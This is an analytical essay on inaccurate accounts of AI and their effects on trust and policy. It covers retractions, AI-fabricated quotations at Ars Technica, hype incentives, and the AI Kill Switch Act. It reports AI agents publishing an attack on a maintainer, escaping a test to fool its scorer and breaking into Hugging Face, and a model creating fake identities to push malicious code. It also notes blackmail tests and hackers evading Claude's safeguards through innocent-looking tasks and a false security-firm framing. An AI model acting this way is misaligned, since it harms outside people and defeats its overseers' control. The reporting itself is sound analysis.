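Retracting the story lowered trust in the broadcaster by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The gain in accuracy was far larger, but it benefits readers rather than the outlet. Freitag and colleagues suggest this helps explain why prominent retractions are rare. The third party's doubts also reduce trust in an outlet that stays silent.

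If corrections persuade people, errors must survive mainly for other reasons. In these experiments, the researchers showed the correction to everyone they had misled, within minutes. Outside the laboratory, many people who read the first story never see the correction. The man who told the Air Force drone story withdrew it, which is the best sort of correction, yet people still bring it up. Even people who see a correction may forget it. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats the effect of a correction as changing over time, and finds that simple reminders made it last significantly longer.

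Corrections to AI stories also tend to start late, because the evidence takes time to obtain. NHTSA's claim about Autosteer circulated for nearly two years before outsiders could check it, and a correction to the original announcement could not reach every article that had repeated it.

### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun was looking for bugs to fix in other people's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected the agent's contribution. A post attacking Shambaugh then appeared under the agent's name. Anthropic's researchers cited this case as their example from outside the laboratory in their work on misbehaving agents. Futurism wrote that the agent "seemingly" published the attack. That qualification was sensible because readers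 can't tell from the post alone whether a person had asked for it.

The technology site Ars Technica published its account on Friday 13 February. The article attributed quotations to a blog post in which Shambaugh had explained what happened, but he said they "were not written by me, never existed", according to Techdirt. He had spoken to several reporters, but Ars Technica had not contacted him.

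Ars Technica replaced the article with an apology two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In the site's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure. He wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases, and that the site had covered the risks of relying on AI tools for years. 404 Media first reported the retraction in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

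Senior AI reporter Benj Edwards, one of the two authors, took the blame. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, a summary of Futurism's report, quotes him as saying that he was working in bed with a fever and little sleep. He had tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to "extract relevant verbatim source material". OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) names ChatGPT as a second tool involved. Ars Technica later fired Edwards.

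The tool's job was to copy out quotations, and a reporter was responsible for using them, so calling the article "AI-written" would also be a mistake. Copying sounds safer than writing, which may be why a specialist in AI trusted a tool with it. But a language model asked for an exact passage can produce a new sentence in the same style that looks just like a real quotation. The mechanisms described so far mostly distort something that exists, so a reader can find the source and see what changed, but an invented quotation has no source to find.

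Anyone could have checked these quotations against the blog post in a few minutes. Shambaugh exposed them quickly because he was following the coverage and was certain of what he had written. If the tool had invented a crash rate or a summary of a test report, no particular person would have been in a position to object, and the mistake might still be online. False quotations are therefore probably overrepresented, relative to false numbers, among the errors that come to light.

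One retraction isn't enough to estimate the error rate of AI-assisted journalism. The hallucination rates that AI companies publish don't provide that estimate either, because a general test of made-up answers doesn't measure how accurately a model copies quotations. Even if a tool invented only one quotation in 50, about 18% of articles with ten quotations would contain at least one invented quotation. Human reporters also misquote people, so a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same task.

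The OECD's summary of the affair is marked as AI-generated, and it gets the main facts right. Human reporters had already established what happened when the system wrote it. A system summarizing the original article would have had only the invented quotations to work from.

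## Who gains when AI is described inaccurately?

People can benefit from errors about AI that nobody planned, as when a journalist's careless headline helps a company. A company can also mislead deliberately and gain nothing. Explaining a group's interests can show that it benefits, but intent is harder to prove. Internal complaints like the one at Presto rarely become public, so most accusations of deliberate hype rest only on the accused group's interests.

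### Which errors suit which groups

Developers gain when people overestimate their products, as the AI-washing prosecutions illustrate. After an accident, they would also like the public to overlook their staff's mistakes. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects even to calling AI companies "labs", because the word hides that they are businesses trying to raise billions of dollars. Exaggeration also benefits existing shareholders while it lasts, at the expense of investors who buy shares at inflated prices.

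An arms maker can profit when some people overestimate a weapon's autonomy and others underestimate it. STM promoted the machine learning in its Kargu-2 drone to armies, then stressed the operator's role after the UN report. Each description suited its audience, though both could be true of a drone whose autonomous mode nobody switched on.

News outlets gain readers from frightening stories. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls such language "great for clickbait headlines", and Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Debunking also attracts readers. The Washington Post's editorial writers objected to the word "escapes", according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

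Campaigners for strict rules gain when AI looks powerful and hard to control. Stop Killer Robots was pressing for a treaty when it cut the mention of ordinary drones from the UN Panel's sentence. After OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure of a break-in, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligence. That break-in was real, so a campaigner could gain from an accurate story.

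Opponents of regulation gain when AI's dangers look invented. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit one's own business, for example by backing requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

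A critic known for arguing that AI is overrated gains from inaccurate accounts that make AI look weak, and loses standing when it improves. This gives the critic a reason to be slow to change their mind, though it doesn't make any particular criticism wrong.

### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word criti-hype for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

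*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) treats criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts the seller's claims, as a barrier to regulating software sold to recognise emotions. A campaigner who warns that such software will expose workers' private feelings, for example, assumes that it works. If the software can't read feelings, the danger is that an employer will believe its wrong answers. A privacy rule would not address that danger, but a rule against selling products that don't work would.

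The argument applies only if the seller's claim is exaggerated, and someone has to check that first. If a product does what its maker says, a critic who repeats the claim as a warning is describing the product accurately.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) extends the idea from critics to the company itself. Klonick wrote that OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face attack "doubles as an advertisement", because the company blamed the failure on how capable and persistent its models were. OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into a programme that offers the same models for defence. Klonick thinks OpenAI described a real failure in the way that suited the company best, not that it staged the attack.

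Klonick errs in the other direction by concluding that the models got out because "someone left the door open". OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, but the models also found and used a software flaw that nobody had known about, as OpenAI had said in the part of its account that sounded most like a boast.

### Does the word "rogue" protect the company?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI. Khlaaf said it excuses the company and makes its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, argued that human-like language "points attention at the wrong problem" because the real trouble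 is a race in which companies treat security as a delay.

On 5 July OpenAI's monitoring revealed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the internal tool that the agents were using as a message board. According to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, the company made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A story about agents going rogue easily leaves out the decision to restart. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the models' behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it.

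Monitoring of the agents had raised alerts and staff had carried on, but Khlaaf told PBS that the agents had run with "no monitoring". The accurate account makes OpenAI look worse than Khlaaf's does.

It is plausible that the word "rogue" has protected OpenAI, but this is harder to show and remains unproven. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, so the language has not kept investigators away, though it could still influence what they conclude. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that human-like terms deflect scrutiny while adding to excitement. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the same story, one with the word "rogue" and one without, and asking who was to blame.

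The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not OpenAI, described the agents in the most human terms, in a popular essay about agent "civilizations" whose members "sacrificed" themselves. In its report, OpenAI had attributed the behaviour to extreme persistence, unauthorised communication and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Patel replied to critics that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without words such as "intention" and "motivation". OpenAI may have benefited from the essay, but that isn't evidence that the company wanted the public to think in those terms.

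Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for their models even though they don't fully control them. It rejects the assumption, made in some of the debate, that attributing any independence to AI agents reduces the company's share of the blame. A carmaker doesn't escape responsibility by saying that its brakes fail unpredictably. However, AI companies often have customers and partners they can blame. The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted by Fortune's Kamal Ahmed, calls the result "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer and the user can each claim that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

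### What disclosure costs

Alarming disclosures may advertise a company's AI, but they can also harm the company. OpenAI's led to government inquiries, and Jake Williams, a security specialist, asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this harm outweighs what it gained by looking powerful.

Anthropic faced a backlash in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report. The report covered an early version of the blackmail test and another test in which the model alerted authorities to unethical use. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that headlines announced the model "will scheme", people on social media attacked its "ratting behavior", and some pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

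Goldman feared that other companies would disclose less to avoid similar treatment. The examples in the article don't show this, because they came before the backlash. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying the model was not a "frontier" model.

The evidence from later events is mixed. Anthropic has continued to report its models' misconduct, including the break-ins it found in July 2026. OpenAI also reported on the Hugging Face attack, but it had less choice because the victim had already gone public and told the police. Any count of incidents would omit those that companies did not disclose.

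The worry about incentives is still sound, because a company that never searches its own transcripts has nothing embarrassing to report and will look safer than one that searches and publishes what it finds. Critics can avoid rewarding companies for not searching by judging them on both the failure and how it became known, as the Philadelphia police did when they criticised Anthropic's delay.

### The spying campaign of 2025

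In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code to attack companies and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They divided the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a security firm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, while humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation.

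In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described much more human work. People had built the framework that ran Claude, and Klein called building it the hardest part. A person also had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them for weaknesses. Klein estimated that without Claude, the operation would have needed a team of about ten.

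Both accounts can be true, because the percentage depends on which work one counts. Suppose people spend 100 hours building the framework, and each target then takes the equivalent of 100 hours of work, of which the AI does 85. After one target, the AI has done 85 of 200 hours, or about 43%. After 30 targets, it has done 2,550 of 3,100, or 82%. These invented numbers show how a campaign could depend on skilled people and still let them attack far more targets than before. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it had calculated its figure.

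Anthropic also overstated the AI's request rate, first writing "thousands of requests per second" and correcting this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". CyberScoop wrongly reported that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had written that they tried to breach roughly 30 and succeeded in a small number of cases.

Outside experts mostly objected to what Anthropic's report left out. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces that other defenders can search for in their own systems, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, but Anthropic published none. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research groups. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf", and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash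 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene.

MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, now has an entry on the campaign. The entry counts as independent confirmation only if MITRE had evidence beyond Anthropic's report.

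Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI "is going to destroy us" without regulation, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported. He accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models, which anyone can download, regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models, so it had an interest too. Sacks had made much the same accusation a month before Anthropic published its report on the espionage plot, so he can't have based it on the report's faults.

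The announcement did promote Claude. Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers had used also made Claude crucial for defence, and said that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. But it also admitted that the hackers had got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude sometimes invented passwords, which would be unusual admissions in an advertisement. The missing detail is a good reason to doubt the 80–90% figure, but not to think that the campaign never happened.

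### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, to secure their software. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes the delay to worry among Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic claimed Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. LeCun dismissed the alarm as hype, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the threat "overblown".

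Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws (write attacks that use them), about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Anthropic's most striking claim, that its model had found "thousands of flaws", was about finding flaws, where the evidence of a leap is weaker than it is for exploiting them. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many flaws an older model or an ordinary scanning tool would have found in the same programs for the same money. Marcus had a point about finding flaws, but the jump in exploiting them gave Anthropic good reason for caution.

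A limited release can make a product look more desirable, and it introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest companies. It also cost Anthropic sales to everyone else. Klonick reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. If Anthropic's own warnings contributed to that decision, the publicity they brought came at a high financial cost. The public evidence shows that the danger was partly real and that Anthropic gained attention from it, but not which mattered more to the people who decided to limit the release.

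### Who gains when real incidents are dismissed

A Platformer columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, collected social media posts dismissing the Hugging Face attack, including the claim that it was a marketing pitch. The columnist points out that "follow the money" can sound shrewd and still lead to a conspiracy theory, as when climate deniers accuse scientists of being in it for the money.

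Companies can also have a financial interest in dismissing AI's dangers. The week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. A coalition led by Nvidia also published a letter arguing that open models strengthen defence. Hugging Face was a real example, since it had turned to Chinese open models when it could not use the leading American ones against the intruders. The letter also acknowledged that developers lose control of an open model once they release it. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, so even one company can have interests on both sides.

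Evidence from people who don't sell AI helps test the marketing explanation. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that an agent running on Mythos had tried during a test to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A testing institute has no model to sell, though it does gain if its work looks important.

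Some critics have accepted such evidence. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, calls most stories about runaway AI self-serving marketing but says the Hugging Face attack deserves attention. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, went further in October, comparing the agents to "a car with defective brakes". Six months earlier, Marcus had doubted the alarm over Mythos, but the two positions are consistent because an unreliable system can be dangerous without being especially capable.

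## Have inaccurate accounts changed laws, policy or investment?

Officials often cite a striking story about AI to support a decision they have already made, so finding a false story in a speech doesn't show that the story changed anything. A fair test has three parts. The account must be *on record*, meaning it appears in an official document or in the record of a particular decision. It must have been *wrong* when the decision-maker used it, whether or not anyone knew that yet. It must also have been *decisive*, meaning the decision would probably have been different without it.

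Nobody can rerun a decision without the false story, so evidence that the story was decisive is always indirect. The most useful evidence is a draft written before the story came out or a change in the decision after the story was corrected. NHTSA, for example, included the false claim that human error causes 94% of crashes in a federal policy. The agency later dropped the figure without turning against automated cars, so the claim was probably not decisive.

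### The study of materials scientists

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials. Some got it earlier than others, so they could be compared with those still waiting. Scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*. The scientists who were already the best gained the most.

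The result did not fit the views of either of the student's mentors. David Autor hoped AI would narrow the gap between experts and other workers, and Daron Acemoglu doubted it would make people much more productive. In their Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart write that the result "resembled the messiness of real life".

In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to both professors with doubts about the paper. The tool seemed too good for 2022, its supposed date, and Elkan thought a company with such a tool would boast about it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning. Both later told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The Journal also found that the number of teams of scientists fell from 421 in an April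 2024 draft to 221 in a September draft, while the share of ideas that came from AI fell from over three-quarters to 57%.

MIT announced on 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. MIT has not published its review, but the Journal concluded that he appears to have invented the entire study.

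Some readers had suspected this without inside information. A critic writing for the Good Science Project, who had raised problems months before MIT's statement, read the appendices and asked whether a first-year student had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand. A blogger asks in *AI, materials, and fraud, oh my* why a company would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to one student instead of publishing them.

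A witness had already cited the paper in testimony to Congress in November 2024. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also used it to argue that AI as capable as people could arrive by 2030, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a forum post whose author admits to having believed the paper too. On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, summarised it in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) and gave the 44% as a finding. Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited it in a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (2025).

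Autor and Acemoglu had taken their concerns to MIT's discipline committee in February, so both officials relied on the paper after its main backers had lost confidence in it. The officials couldn't have known this because the review was confidential. Confidentiality protects students who turn out to be innocent, but in this case it kept the public from learning about the concerns for about three months.

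Neither document records a decision. The briefing cited the paper to show that studies disagreed about which workers gain from AI. Lagarde cited it to argue that AI would probably increase inequality between workers, but she also cited two other studies, on running a business and on investing, for the same point. Her argument would have been only a little weaker without the paper.

### The 80% ransomware figure

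Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025 a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software, examined more than 2,800 ransomware attacks. It attributed about 80% of those in 2024 to groups that used AI. The school then claimed in a headline on its website that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI.

That is a different claim. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot to write the emails for five, all 100 are attacks by a group that uses AI, but only five involve AI. The paper also had little evidence that the groups used AI at all. Kevin Beaumont, the British researcher who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, complained that it labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. Its examples included Emotet, a malicious program that he said had not existed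 for years.

MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn. Michael Siegel, who co-wrote it, said the team was revising it and that its main point was that attackers were increasingly using AI. That may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the 80% figure.

No known law or recorded government decision uses the figure. Companies may have bought security software because of it, which would have benefited Safe Security, but no such purchase is known.

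### The 95% of pilots that fail

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Their source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, which develops technology for AI agents. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The report counted a tool built for a particular business task as successful only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone a little time unnoticed would count as a failure. By this standard 5% of organisations had succeeded, but only 20% had run a pilot, so a quarter of those that ran one succeeded and 75% failed. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had reached full use, a success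 rate of 80%. The report's text blurred these distinctions, and journalists later did the same.

The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it is only two or three of them, and the true share could easily be from about 1% to 16%. The researchers acknowledged that their figures came from individual interviews rather than company accounts, and that organisations might define success differently.

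On 19 August, the day after Fortune covered the report, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by about 1.5%. Nvidia fell by 3.5% and the software company Palantir by more than 9%. Press coverage linked the fall to the report, and some investors probably sold because of it. Investors also had other reasons to sell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and the head of the US central bank was about to give an important speech. The index recovered some of its losses on 22 August, after the speech.

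Share prices don't show why people sold. A company cancelling an AI project and citing the report as its reason would be better evidence of a lasting effect. The largest investors, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, instead raised their spending plans that October.

None of these three studies had been peer reviewed, but all carried MIT's name, which many readers probably took as a sign that someone at the university had checked them.

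### The Libya drone in the weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The story that a Kargu-2 drone had hunted soldiers in Libya broke in May 2021, about half a year before an important conference to review the treaty. Campaigners eagerly used the story, and Stop Killer Robots circulated a trimmed quotation from the UN report.

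UNIDIR also urged governments to study the case before the conference, but did not claim that the drone had acted alone. Its answer to whether autonomous warfare had arrived was "It's impossible to say. And that's exactly the point." It argued that a treaty that depended on a definition of autonomy would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell how the Kargu-2 had worked, and that diplomats had spent too little time on verification. It also argued that the first users of autonomous weapons would be armies willing to tolerate unreliable ones, rather than rich and cautious states.

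The account in UN documents was hedged, and it was mostly campaigners and the press who presented it as certain. Neither version led to a treaty. About 30 countries had called for a ban before the Libyan drone was reported, and several military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed binding rules afterwards. The convention works by consensus, and its December 2021 conference agreed only to continue the talks. The story may have given diplomats a vivid example to argue about, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position.

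### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the technical reports were still a month away. The bill looks like it was written in a hurry and based on an early, inaccurate account.

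The dates suggest that news of the Hugging Face break-in did not prompt the kill switch bill. The posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and does not mention it. The definitions and thresholds that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes in the introduced version match the draft's, so the sponsors don't seem to have rewritten the core of the bill after the news.

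*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) gets the order wrong in the other direction in its headline, though its text gives the correct dates. The sponsors introduced the bill ten days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and only the draft came before the public disclosure.

The sponsors then attached the incident to a bill that fits it badly. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "recently went rogue" and hacked its way into Hugging Face, and that their bill addresses the problems the incident caused. OpenAI later named a different, unreleased model as the main driver of the attack. The draft's wording raises larger difficulties:

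- A "covered incident", which a company must report within 15 days, has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that they had left it once they entered another company's servers, since the draft defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".
- The bill covers companies that offer the technology to others. OpenAI had not yet released the model that did most of the damage.
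- The company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, a new one would escape the rules in its first year, when its makers know least about it.

The sponsors' other example has a similar problem. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export rule to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline, because it thought their safeguards were too weak to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. Lieu reasonably calls this an improvised use of a trade law. But under the draft, Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so an official who wanted to act on weak safeguards before an incident would still have to improvise.

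Lieu's article *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), published on 14 August, told the July version of the Hugging Face story, in which the model had sought the answer key and "was just trying to finish its homework". This fairly reflected what OpenAI had said by then. Twelve days later, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had mainly been trying to fool the test's scorer.

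The correction makes the incident more alarming, so it hardly weakens the case for regulation, but it does change which rule would have helped. OpenAI was able to stop its agents but continued testing despite the warnings in June and July, so a shutdown switch would not have helped without a duty to use it. A duty to pause a test after such a warning, or to tell someone outside the company about it, would address that failure more directly, but the draft excludes tests from the incidents that companies must report.

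In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to the Democratic leadership in the House, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. If Congress does, the Hugging Face story may have helped win votes for the bill, although it did not inspire the bill's text.

### How the cases score

| Account | On record? | Wrong when used? | Decisive? | Parts met |
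|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials study | Yes, in a briefing for Congress and an ECB speech | Yes | No evidence | 2 |
| 80% of ransomware | Not in any known decision | Yes | No evidence | 1 |
| 95% of pilots | Only in press reports about share prices | Yes, as a failure rate for pilots | Possibly, for a few days' trading | 1 |
| Libya drone acted alone | Only in hedged form | Yes, in its certainty | No | 1 |
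| Hugging Face attack | Yes, in the sponsors' statements | Yes, on the model and the motive | Not for the bill's text | 2 |

None of the five meets all three parts of the test. That doesn't prove that inaccurate accounts have little influence. A vivid story can affect what politicians worry about without appearing in any document, and the test can't detect that.

Two less famous cases come closer to showing such an effect. One is Nate, a shopping app that allegedly relied on people to complete its purchases. To convict its founder of securities fraud, prosecutors must show that his false statements were material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would have considered them important. That wouldn't quite prove that Nate's investors would not have invested if they had known the truth, but few of them would probably have backed an AI company with an automation rate of zero.

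The other is an account that made a system look safer than it was. Cruise's crash reports were official documents, and they were wrong when Cruise filed them because they left out the dragging of a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, once it had learned of the dragging, and might well have acted sooner if Cruise had been open from the start. In both cases, the decision-makers relied on a company for facts they couldn't easily check. By contrast, a member of Congress who hears an inaccurate statistic about AI usually has many other reasons for a vote.

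### Sound policies with bad examples

A policy can be right even if the story used to support it is false. Lieu's article also points out that factories, subways and power grids have emergency stops, and that argument would hold even if no AI agent had ever left its test environment. UNIDIR's case for better verification likewise did not depend on what the Kargu-2 had done.

A simple way to check whether an argument depends on an example is to remove the example and see what support remains. Lagarde's argument about inequality still has the support of two other studies, but the claim that automated cars would remove the "root cause" of 94% of crashes has no support without that figure.

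This defence is limited because people design rules around the failure they have in mind, so an inaccurate account can lead a government with a sensible goal to adopt the wrong rule. Someone who pictures a machine that nobody can stop will ask for an off switch, while someone who has read about the ignored alerts will ask who had the authority to switch the machine off.

Later events can also support a warning that began with a bad example. The 2023 story of an American drone killing its operator described an imaginary event, but three years later OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in pursuit of a test score. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said that "unauthorized hacks of other companies" made his bill more urgent. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases of their own models getting into outside systems during testing.

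Those disclosures are good evidence for a warning made in August 2026, but they don't strengthen the evidence anyone had in 2023 or make an inaccurate figure accurate. Similarly, AI's recent successes in mathematics make it more believable that AI can speed up research, but they don't support the claim that it helped one company's scientists find 44% more materials in 2022. Vague warnings are also the easiest to prove right. "AI will do something its makers did not intend" was almost certain to come true, so the person who made that prediction deserves less credit than someone who predicted how it would happen.

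### When people dismiss true reports

False stories may also do harm by making people disbelieve true ones, but two possible examples are inconclusive. Years of exaggerated claims had given the people who called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt on social media some reason for suspicion, but they might have written the same posts anyway if they already distrusted AI companies. Beaumont was sceptical of Anthropic's espionage report, which was published just after he had exposed the ransomware paper, but he could have made the same objection to the hacking techniques it described whatever he thought of the earlier paper.

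No study seems to have measured this effect for news about AI, and the nearest evidence comes from other subjects. Emma Hoes and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, common ways of fighting misinformation, including fact-checks, made people less likely to believe false statements but also more sceptical of true ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, which is what one would expect if people stop listening to warnings. But people who hear a tornado warning must decide within minutes whether to take shelter, and few readers of AI news face such an urgent decision.

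The clearest harm on record is small. Dugan and Lahart report that after the materials study collapsed, MIT economists discussed inspecting graduate students' raw data, and honest students went out of their way to prove their work was real. Acemoglu expects people in economics to "become more paranoid". Some of that paranoia is useful, since a request for the raw data might have stopped the paper in 2024.

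A correction can also remove a true finding along with a false one. Within days of MIT's statement, the Congressional Research Service deleted the study from its briefing and explained why, whereas the ECB's online copy of Lagarde's speech has no note. In the two studies that remained in the briefing, less experienced workers gained the most from AI. The Service kept its conclusion that these findings "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect, although the disagreement that had justified it was gone. Lagarde had also cited two other studies, available since 2023, in which strong performers gained more. The briefing had never included them, so a member of Congress who reads the corrected version would see only evidence that AI helps less experienced workers most.

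## How accurate are the databases of AI incidents?

Anyone who wants more than a single anecdote about AI's harms is likely to turn to an incident database, which gathers hundreds or thousands of public accounts. An entry can match the news stories behind it and still be wrong, because the stories were wrong. The number of entries also depends heavily on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit, so it can rise while harm stays the same.

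### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors. Someone submits a document, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing entry or falls outside the database's scope. The editor then tries to establish the date, who developed and deployed the system, and whom it harmed. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), one editor says the most important challenge is deciding whether something is an incident.

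*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the collection largely reflects what about 120 people read.

The database uses four terms that are easy to confuse:

- A *report* is a single document, such as a news article or a court filing.
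- An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. One incident can have dozens of reports.
- An *issue* is a harm that an AI system could cause but that has not yet happened or come to light.
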